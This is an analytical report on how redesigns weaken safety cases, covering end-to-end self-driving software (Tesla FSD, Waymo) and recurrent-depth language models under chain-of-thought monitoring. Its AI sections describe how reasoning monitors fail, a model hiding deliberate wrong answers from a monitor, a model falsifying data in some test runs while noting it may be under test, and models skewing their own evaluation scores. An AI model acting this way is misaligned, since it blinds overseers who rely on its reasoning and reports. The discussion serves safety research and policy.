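- Do users and business customers who hear about a change do anything differently?

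## Does end-to-end learning invalidate a driving system's safety case?

Switching from modular to end-to-end driving software invalidates only part of the old safety case. Following one claim through both designs shows how much the developer has to redo.

### A pedestrian in the car's path

The claim is that the car stops for a pedestrian in its path. In the invented modular car described earlier, the perception module missed 3 pedestrians in 100,000 recorded crossings, and the rules always brake for every pedestrian it marks. Suppose the brakes also failed once in ten million test stops. The car hits the pedestrian only if at least one of these steps fails, so the chance of a collision is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure, or just over 3 in 100,000. Three misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so a careful engineer would claim, with 95% confidence, only that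 perception misses fewer than about 8 in 100,000.

A real safety case would need more lines, such as a measured error rate for the prediction module, because someone standing on the kerb is in the car's path only if they are about to step out. But the engineers could still measure each part separately and add up the failures.

Now suppose that one network replaces perception, prediction and planning.

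| Supporting claim | Evidence for the modular car | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian in time. | Detection rate in recorded crossings | Lapses, unless the developer shows that braking depends on a readable detection signal |
| Detection leads to braking. | Reviewers read the rule | Lapses, because there is no rule to read |
| The brakes stop the car within a known distance. | Brake tests | Survives, if the new software brakes within the tested range |
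| The car stops for a dummy on a test track. | Track tests of the old software | The procedure survives, but the developer has to run it again |

The developer has to fill the first two gaps with tests of the whole car, which are harder to run. Engineers can test a perception module on recorded video because detecting a pedestrian doesn't change what happens next in the recording. But if the new driving software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the rest of the video no longer matches what would have happened. Waymo, which runs the leading American robotaxi service, gives this in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) as a reason for using simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. A developer that relies on simulated crossings also has to show that the simulated pedestrians look and behave enough like real ones, which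 the old safety case didn't require.

### How far old mileage carries over

Driving on the road tests the whole system at once, so it might seem to avoid these problems. Suppose that a car has a constant chance *r* of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is then e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the car's fatal crash rate is about 3/*N* per mile.

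*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the car would have to drive without a death just to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

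Injury rates can be measured much sooner than death rates. RAND puts reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles, which the same hundred cars could drive in about two months. After a redesign, a developer with a large fleet could soon find out whether injuries had become more common, but it might redesign the car again before it could tell whether deaths had.

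The formula assumes *r* stays the same for all *N* miles. A new design may have a different *r*, so nobody can add its miles to the old ones without first arguing that the rate hasn't risen. Koopman made this point to Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, when people in the industry were speculating that Waymo would switch. He said that an end-to-end Waymo would be "a completely different vehicle" and that anyone who claimed the safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim".

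But most redesigns keep some of the old system, so discarding every old mile would waste evidence. One option is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old design drove 275 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 10 million. If the old miles count for nothing, the upper bound on the new design's death rate is 30 per 100 million miles. If each counts as half a mile, the bound is about 2, and if they count in full, it is just over 1. The bound depends mostly on the fraction, and 10 million new miles are far too few to show whether the engineer chose it well.

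Estimating the fraction therefore requires knowing what changed. If the developer has replaced the planner, old miles are poor evidence about planning but still good evidence about brake wear or cameras that work loose. Engineers can also run the new software on old recordings and compare its decisions with the old ones. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers checking candidate updates in a similar way before release. If the two versions would nearly always have done the same thing, most of the old miles remain informative. But fatal crashes come from rare situations, and a new design could behave identically in 99.9% of recordings and still differ in those situations. An outsider who doesn't know which parts the developer replaced can't begin to estimate the fraction.

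### Tesla's version 12 and its successors

Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, as driver assistance. The car steers, brakes and chooses lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated FSD version 12 in a live drive in August 2023. InsideEVs quotes him as saying that "there is no line of code that says there is a roundabout", whereas version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++, a programming language. At one stop sign the car slowed but didn't stop. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely. In version 11, a reviewer could at least have looked for the code that handled stop signs. A network trained on human driving can pick up human habits, and a reviewer can find out which ones only by testing its behaviour.

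Tesla customers began receiving FSD version 12 in early 2024. In one sentence of the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla said that a single network trained on millions of video clips now handled city streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Tesla thus disclosed that the design had changed, and roughly how, but the sentence did not cover which earlier tests still applied.

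The change was also partial. According to Fortune (2025), highway driving stayed on hand-written code until the end of September 2024, so for months the car used one design in town and another on the highway, under one product name. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence that the company assembled to win European approval, counts about 422 million FSD miles in 2024 for cars with the company's newer computer. By its quarterly figures, about 226 million of those were highway miles from before October. More than half of the year's total is therefore weak evidence of how an end-to-end system drives.

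Fortune reported a case in which such mixing misled people. Musk had praised crowd-sourced figures that showed a steep improvement over version 12.5, but the 12.5 data came from both before and after the highway switch. When only data from after the switch was counted, the improvement on highways was much more gradual.

Tesla has kept changing the system since. In October 2025, version 14 moved navigation and routing into the network, according to release notes published by Electrek (2025). Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) describes a new vision encoder, the part that turns camera images into signals for the rest of the network. In the same update, Tesla rebuilt the software that translates the network into instructions for the car's computer, and claims the car now reacts 20% faster.

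Version 15 of Tesla's FSD reached its first customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release planned for December. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, quotes release notes that describe upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Version 15 has another new vision encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos and also uses in its humanoid robot. The network has begun to learn navigation from Tesla drivers' routes, at first only near the start and end of a trip.

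Musk called version 15 an entirely new architecture, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026). That description is too vague to help someone revise a safety case. A new vision encoder could invalidate earlier tests of how the car sees pedestrians, while learned navigation might affect only which street it takes. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something serious, but it doesn't give the starting figure or the conditions, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. 凤凰网 adds that 25 times fewer interventions would not mean 25 times fewer crashes.

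### What Tesla's crash figures can support

Tesla has published more crash data on an end-to-end system than anyone else. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one every 660,000 miles, according to Electrek.

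In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called an earlier version of this comparison "marketing puffery". One of his complaints was that the average American car is more than 12 years old, so the comparison partly measures the benefits of a newer car. Tesla acknowledges several limits of its method, including one that works against Tesla. Drivers don't report many crashes to the police, which makes the average driver look safer than they are.

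A better comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking. In the European evidence, cars using FSD had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than these cars, depending on the type of road. Tesla says it could not adjust these figures for traffic, weather or time of day, and drivers may switch FSD on when the driving is easy. The figures also cover the software and its supervising driver together, so they don't measure how the software would perform alone.

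Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not show which design produced the result. Tesla breaks its figures down by road type and by quarter, but not by software version. Tesla says its nearly 2 billion FSD miles in 2025 show a system "proven in use", but about 85% of those miles came before version 14. If crash rates keep falling through several redesigns, that is some reason to trust the company's engineering process, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of the next version.

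The test drives in Europe covered fewer miles but were better controlled. Tesla reports almost a million miles there with no collision caused by FSD. By the 3/*N* formula, that is compatible with a rate as high as one collision every 330,000 miles, which would be worse than Tesla's figure for the average American driver.

Tesla also drove fixed routes in six European cities and recorded what happened at each crossing, traffic light and roundabout. These results are the closest to the replacement evidence needed for the pedestrian claim. In 47,474 tests at crosswalks, the safety driver intervened 161 times, or about once in 295, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. Taken at face value, these results give an upper bound of about 6 in 100,000 on the rate of safety-critical failures, close to the figure for the invented modular car.

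There are good reasons not to take it at face value. Each test was one encounter with a crosswalk, and some crosswalks may have been empty. The tests came from about 600 drives over the same six routes, so many repeated the same crossing. When the driver intervened, nobody can know for certain what the car would have done. Two years after Musk's car rolled past a stop sign, stop signs had one of the lowest pass rates, at 93%.

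Miles driven on older software versions keep their full value as training data. A recording from a car running version 11 can help train version 15, though it can't show that version 15 is safe. In January 2026, Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek.

### The dispute over end-to-end design

Tesla mainly argues that the readable interfaces between modules were never very good. qwagrox, in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, quotes Elluswamy's view that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". If the perception module passes on only a box around a pedestrian, for instance, the planner gets no information about whether she is looking at her phone, however well engineers have tested both modules. End-to-end training lets the network pass along whatever helps it drive.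 Elluswamy also argues that human values are very hard to write down as code and easier to learn from data.

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he concedes that Tesla used to prefer modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Debugging and safety cases both require engineers to trace a bad outcome back to a particular part. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible" with end-to-end learning.

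Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, made the case against Tesla's approach early. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the company's chief technology officer and chief executive, concluded that end-to-end learning was "neither necessary nor sufficient". Their example was a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child might run out. Driving slowly is safer but holds up traffic. They think the public, through regulation, should have a say in how cars make this trade-off, and a regulator can't easily set the speed if the choice is spread through a network's weights. This is close to the kind of judgment that Elluswamy thinks nobody can write down properly, and if he is right, Mobileye's rule would often be wrong, even though it would be easy to review.

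Mobileye's objection about performance has held up less well. In 2023, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put the time between failures in Musk's demonstration at roughly one hour, and they doubted that more data would close the gap. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate that version 15 would go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions if Tesla's 25-fold claim is right. That would be far better than one failure an hour, though it is still far from evidence about deaths.

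Their objection about control has held up better and matters more for safety cases. They warned that correcting one mistake in a large network can make it worse at something else. Engineers can rewrite a modular car's roundabout rules and still rely on its earlier pedestrian detection results. But training an end-to-end car to handle roundabouts better may also change how it treats pedestrians, so the developer has to test both again. The pedestrian evidence can go out of date every time the car is retrained, long after the architecture change.

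Waymo has more relevant experience than Mobileye, since it operates driverless cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at Waymo's scale. Axios notes that this position also suits Waymo commercially, because the standards it wants others to meet favour a company with a 15-year head start. Waymo has not published the tests behind the statement, so it is informed testimony that others cannot check.

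Waymo calls its early collection of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and has gradually merged them into fewer, larger models. Its 200 million driverless miles therefore come from more than one design, so Koopman's warning applies to Waymo too. Even if every mile had come from the same design and nobody had died, the total would still fall short of RAND's 275 million.

### A check around the learned driver

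Waymo uses a hybrid design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that training signals flow through the whole system, as in end-to-end learning, but that the model also produces readable objects and road features. A separate layer on the car checks each path the learned driver proposes and blocks any that would exceed physical limits or break traffic law. Nvidia's system for Mercedes-Benz takes a similar approach, with a rule-based driver ready to take over.

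Such a layer could restore much of the argument about the pedestrian. The developer would need to show that the checker detects her and rejects any path that would hit her, and that the car can still stop when the checker rejects a path. It would no longer need to explain how the learned driver makes decisions. If the developer later replaced the learned driver but left the checker unchanged, much of that evidence would still apply. The developer would have to test how the two work together, though, because a new driver might propose dangerous paths more often, or later, when there is less room to brake.

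The argument depends on how independent the checker is. Waymo calls its layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the same part of the model generates both the car's path and signals for validating it. If the driver and the checker both rely on a component that has missed a pedestrian, the checker may approve a path that hits her. A checker with its own lidar or radar would be less exposed to this problem, but Tesla has removed radar from its cars and can't use such a checker while it relies on cameras alone. Waymo's layer also uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so reviewers can't read all of it as they would a set of braking rules.

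Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, builds a modular end-to-end system from jointly trained blocks for perception, sensor fusion and planning. Its chief technology officer for mobility, Mathias Pillin, said that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. That may improve the driving, but the interfaces may also stop meaning what the engineers think they mean. Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no good answer when someone at a conference asked him how readable the interfaces were. Koopman suggests a layer in the middle that people can "wiretap" to see what the system is doing.

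Outsiders can't rely on the label "end-to-end" to tell these designs apart. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Is End-to-end the Endgame for Level 4 Autonomy?*, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx wrote in July 2025 that even companies claiming an end-to-end network probably kept some conventional code for tasks like localisation and route planning. A regulator that learns only that a car is "end-to-end" doesn't know which parts of an old safety case it can still trust. It would help the regulator more to know whether any system separate from the learned driver can stop the car, and whether the developer has changed that system.

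### What the safety standards ask for

Three industry standards cover the safety of automated driving software, and under all three, safety work continues after a change.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and revisit the analysis when they modify the system. An end-to-end system is likely to have different weaknesses from the modular system it replaces, so the triggering conditions listed for the old design are at best a starting point for the new analysis.

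ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles. It calls for a structured safety argument that covers the training data as well as the finished model, and for continued assurance once the vehicle is in use. This suits end-to-end systems, because new training data can change the car's behaviour as much as a new design can.

UL 4600, whose main author is Koopman, requires a full safety case. When the developer changes the vehicle or its software, it must identify which parts of the case the change affects and update them. It may keep old evidence if it can justify doing so. But UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to FSD (Supervised), however much of the driving the software does.

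None of these standards specifies how much the miles driven before a redesign should count as evidence afterward. The developer makes that judgment, and under UL 4600 an independent assessor reviews it. The standards also do not require the developer to tell a regulator or customer that it has had to rebuild its safety case, though a law or contract may.

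## Does hidden reasoning invalidate a language model's safety case?

A language model with recurrent depth still writes out its reasoning, but the developer can be less sure about what the text leaves out. How much less sure depends on how much reasoning the model can now do without writing anything down, which the developer can measure only roughly.

### Why long reasoning leaves readable text

In a standard transformer, each word passes up through the stack of layers once. A layer processing a new word can use what lower layers computed for earlier words, but not what higher layers computed. A result from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only if the model writes a word and reads it back in. A model with 60 layers can do many calculations in parallel, but if each step of a problem depends on the answer to the previous one, it can complete only about 60 steps before it has to write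 something.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has roughly 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It makes the safety claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand that text by default. The first part follows from the transformer's design. The second is an observation about today's models, which learn language from human writing and mostly keep using words in their ordinary senses, though a model could in principle give words private meanings.

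Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they could have done silently. This means a monitor, usually a second model that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, can catch misbehaviour. But further training can change models' tendency to write their reasoning out. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that monitoring short, easy tasks doesn't by itself give strong evidence of safety, because a model can write harmless-looking text while doing harmful reasoning that it doesn't write down.

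A safety case that relies on monitoring then needs three supporting claims:

- Without writing, the model can't reason well enough to do serious harm.
- Any longer reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought.
- The monitor can understand that text and flags harmful plans in it.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats the first claim as one that developers still need methods to test. It also says they may have to intervene in training to keep the text readable.

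Looping raises the length at which the second claim starts to apply, so the developer has to test the first claim again. A plan that was too long for the old model to work out silently may not be too long for the new one. The third claim depends much more on training. The first claim has a gap even before any architecture change, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They think most severe harms require long planning, but not all do, and there will be more exceptions as companies trust models with more high-stakes work.

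### Counting hidden steps

A small looped model might have two entry layers, a block of four layers that it runs *r* times, and two exit layers. It then runs 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers for each word it writes, which is 8 layers when *r* is 1, 20 when it is 4, and 68 when it is 16. The model stores weights for only eight layers in every case, so its size doesn't show how many layers it runs.

Suppose a plan takes 60 steps, each dependent on the last, and the model can do one step per layer. At *r* = 1 it needs eight passes and has to write at least seven intermediate results, any of which a monitor might catch. At *r* = 16 it can finish in a single pass. Real models use their layers much less efficiently and must learn to use extra loops, so 68 steps per pass is the design's upper limit, not a measure of ability.

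A small variation in the design matters far more than the number of loops. When a looped model processes a new word, it reads stored results from earlier words. If each pass through the loop can read only what the same pass stored earlier, the limit stays at 68. If the first pass can also read what the last pass stored, results return from the end of the loop to its start without becoming text. Each new word can then add 64 layers to the hidden chain, which could be roughly 64,000 layers long after 1,000 words. Redwood Research considers this variant a very substantial increase in hidden computation, but a developer could truthfully call either version a looped transformer.

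Layers are also an awkward unit because engineers disagree about what counts as one. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. They treat the computation as a network of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and every written word. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Nobody can search every possible network, so published figures are upper bounds.

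For a standard transformer, Redwood Research's version of the measure, which it first published in September 2026, comes to approximately

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers represent each word), *S* is the length of the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network can add numbers in pairs, all at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, and adding 4,096 takes twelve.

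With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 82 steps. At this width, the looped example would have a depth of 656 steps at *r* = 1 and 5,576 at *r* = 16. Doubling the width would add four steps per layer, or about 5%, whereas going from 16 loops to 32 would nearly double the total. Developers can therefore make ordinary transformers much bigger without making them much deeper, but looping removes this constraint on depth.

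The two versions differ mainly on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the judgement of whoever does the calculation, while Redwood Research gives a rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, the developer hasn't added outputs with no human meaning, and nobody has modified the model to treat its words as some other kind of data. Under this rule, ordinary training never changes the depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this limitation so that the figure is available before training. A developer that reported only this figure could therefore give a reassuring number for a model whose reasoning is unreadable.

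### What the measurements show

The figures below come from Google DeepMind's open models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the Gemma 3 figures by hand, and the others come from their automatic tool, as reported by Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4,490 |
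| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The larger Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smaller one but only 2.6 times the depth. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. That seems to conflict with the figure of 21,235 for one version of Gemma 4. Part of the gap probably comes from the automatic tool, which overstated depth by about 28% on Gemma 3, and part from the two groups' different definitions of a single step. A regulator would have to specify the method before it could compare two companies' figures. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret designs report their depth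 as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way.

DiffusionGemma shows the limits of the raw depth figure. This text diffusion model starts with a block of random words and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the draft and a set of numbers that people can't read directly. If those numbers count as hidden, the model has 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. But it usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its typical depth is about a third of the figure in the table.

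Engels and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, tested whether the numbers held much hidden reasoning. When they passed only the eight most likely words for each position from one revision to the next, the model scored as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. In a stricter analysis, they kept only words to which the model gave a reasonably high probability, and most of these were guesses at the final text. If people can read those guesses, the depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Tests of monitorability also gave similar results for the two models.

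This large architecture change apparently did little damage to oversight. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how Google trained this model, and that a later one with more reinforcement learning could become much more opaque. Redwood Research still classes the design as deep, and doubts that such techniques for reading a model's internal numbers will keep working as models grow. The example is nonetheless encouraging for a safety case, because the design raised a specific doubt and the developer found an experiment that addressed it.

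### From the 2025 appeal to Astra

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They listed new architectures among the threats to monitorability. They suggested that a company considering a design without a monitorable chain of thought should decide whether to proceed and, if it released the model, document that decision in the system card. Korbak's co-authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

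In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which noted that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. The company released part of the test suite in April 2026, and in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) called monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

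The Information reported on Astra's recurrent depth on 1 September 2026. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI made a vague promise of extra chain-of-thought monitoring in a blog post the same day. Greenblatt warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as quoted by Tech Brew. He and Pachocki had endorsed the same recommendations a year earlier, so they disagreed partly about how far OpenAI had gone.

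Within hours, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which ruled out the most alarming possibilities. A model that fed its internal numbers back into itself for 1,000 steps instead of writing words would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. If Pachocki's figure covers the whole path between readable words, it also rules out a loop whose hidden chain grows with every word.

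But GPT-4 was more than three years old, and safety cases compare a model with its immediate predecessor. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced. Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling is equivalent to years of growth in ordinary transformers. Astra may also be hardly deeper at all, since a company can loop a shorter stack, and Pachocki's statement is consistent with either possibility.

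### What OpenAI disclosed at launch

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged, as the fifth of seven main points, that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gave the details. Some of the clearest comparisons are these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
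| Follows instructions about the form of its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, when testers told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The UK AI Security Institute measured the first row, where the minutes are how long a problem would take a person. The increase of more than eightfold bears directly on the claim that a model can't do much harm without writing down its reasoning. If a sabotage plan were like a competition problem that takes a person 20 minutes to think through, Sol would probably need to write some of it down, while Astra might well not. Real sabotage isn't much like competition mathematics, and the institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. But a safety case needs a much stricter standard than a 50% success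 rate, because a model that silently succeeds one time in twenty could still do serious damage if it gets enough attempts.

The second row concerns whether the reasoning the monitor reads is trustworthy. OpenAI told the models to follow unusual instructions while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. The older GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7% on texts of this length. Astra still followed the instructions less well as its reasoning got longer.

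Other results suggest that part of the safety case still holds. OpenAI told Astra to work covertly on mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw Astra's reasoning and actions detected the work every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent text. Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, and in several tests the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. These results are consistent with the claim that long reasoning has to appear in text, but that claim now applies to fewer tasks.

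*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is still too reassuring. A model can reason in writing about the innocent parts of a harmful plan, such as looking up a timetable, and leave out only the incriminating part. It may therefore be able to plan more without being noticed than the 30.9-minute figure suggests.

OpenAI defended the release mainly on the ground that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to respect security limits and stay within its task. In safety-case terms, the company relied less on the claim that it would catch misbehaviour and more on the claim that Astra would rarely attempt it. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI drew some of its evidence about alignment from reading the chain of thought, which had become less reliable. In one simulated research task run by the evaluation firm Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs,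 compared with 36% for Sol. But in about 41% of samples at one setting, Astra wrote that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI's launch documents do not describe Astra's architecture. The safety overview does not mention recurrent depth or any other architecture change. The system card covers training data and reinforcement learning but does not give the number of layers or loops. In the card's discussion of monitorability, OpenAI writes that it was quite confident "any architectural changes" hadn't caused Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but it does not say what those changes were.

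OpenAI thus followed one of the 2025 recommendations closely by publishing extensive results. It is arguable whether it followed the one about architecture, which concerned designs without a monitorable chain of thought. OpenAI could reasonably reply that Astra still had a monitorable chain of thought, though a worse one. But someone who read only the launch documents would have had no reason to ask about loops.

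### How much of the loss came from the loops

OpenAI's denial in the system card covers only control over written reasoning. Extra loops would most obviously affect what a model can do without writing, and the system card doesn't explain why that ability increased. Korbak went further in public, attributing the entire fall in monitorability to greater capability rather than architecture.

Three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking alignment and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, and architecture was not among them. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much more capable without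 any written reasoning. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If better pretraining can increase silent reasoning, a developer can weaken its safety case without changing the connections between a model's layers.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for this explanation. Extrapolating from earlier models, it estimates that Astra should manage problems of about five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning. The measured figure is three to six times that. The post also notes that OpenAI's earlier research found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their written reasoning, whereas Astra's control grew during the same kind of training. It lists several possible causes of the change, including recurrent depth and training data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor their models.

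The evidence for a missing cause is weak because it compares an extrapolation by eye from a few models with a score that may be inflated. The evidence that this cause is looping is weaker still. Raschka thinks a stronger model needs to write less, and adds that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. No published result shows how much doubling a model's depth improves its ability to reason without writing, so knowing Astra's exact depth wouldn't settle the matter.

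OpenAI might be able to settle much of it with little work. If Astra still works with fewer loops, the company could repeat the mathematics test at several settings and see how quickly the 30.9 minutes falls. A steep fall would suggest that the loops are responsible, while no change would rule them out. The test could mislead if Astra had learned to depend on a fixed number of loops, because its performance would then collapse for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning. OpenAI has more information about the cause than anyone else, but also the strongest interest in the answer, so its confidence deserves some weight but can't replace the experiment.

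### What this means for a duty tied to architecture

A law that required a report only when the architecture changed would have covered both DiffusionGemma, where tests found little loss of monitorability, and Astra, where the loss was large but its cause is disputed. It would not have covered changes made only to training. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but said it would expect enough of this pressure to cause one. If Pachocki is right about pretraining, such a law would often miss the largest threat to the safety case too.

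A disclosure duty triggered by falling test scores would fit the safety case better. Astra would have triggered it whatever the cause, and the regulator would have learned the most important fact, that the scores had fallen. But a developer gets these scores only after training the model, when it has already spent the money and has a product waiting. A capable model may also be able to influence its scores. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, monitors caught less of its cheating, and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this ability to produce misleading results.

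A developer can calculate opaque serial depth from a model's design plans, and nothing the model does during testing can change the result. The figure is therefore a useful supplement to test scores, especially as an early warning, but a poor substitute for them. It would have to cover the highest number of loops the developer intends to use, because the developer could raise a low setting after the test. Redwood Research points out that the measure wouldn't register, for instance, a switch from several deep models that exchange text to several that exchange unreadable numbers. It also gives one recent open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a high score because of what Redwood Research considers a technical quirk.

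In a reporting rule, the choice of which earlier model to compare against matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose a rule required developers to file a report whenever a model's depth doubled. By Pachocki's account, Astra would not have triggered the rule if compared with GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have if compared with the previous model.

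## What vehicle regulators learn when software changes

Europe already has a rule about which software changes carmakers must report. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies to vehicles that can accept software updates. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes common vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries. The European Union made it compulsory for new types of car in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. The United States does not apply it. Tesla sells versions of FSD (Supervised) in both Europe and the United States, so its record allows a rough comparison of the two regulatory systems.

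### An update under UN Regulation 156

Before regulators assess any particular car, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it plans, tests, records and delivers updates. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering firm, the manufacturer submits documents describing these procedures, declares that they comply, and demonstrates them to the approval authority. The certificate needs extending after at most three years. Some countries routinely accept each other's vehicle approvals, but several of their delegations opposed recognising these certificates automatically, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making.

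The manufacturer also labels the software behind each approved function with an identification number, the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the relevant UN regulation. Driver-assistance software approved under Regulation 171 would have an R171SWIN. According to itemis, a company that sells compliance tools, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions each number covers. But the number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector who finds the same number on a car before and after an update can therefore conclude that the manufacturer thought the update irrelevant to the approval, but not that the software is the same.

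Before each update, the manufacturer asks whether the update affects an approved system, and whether it adds, alters or switches on functions that were absent at approval. It also asks whether the approval file needs new entries and whether the old test results still cover the modified car. The last question is similar to one that comes up in a safety case after a redesign, and here the manufacturer answers it alone. If it concludes by its own judgement that nothing relevant has changed, it records its reasons and sends out the update. The authority can inspect the records later, but nothing prompts it to do so.

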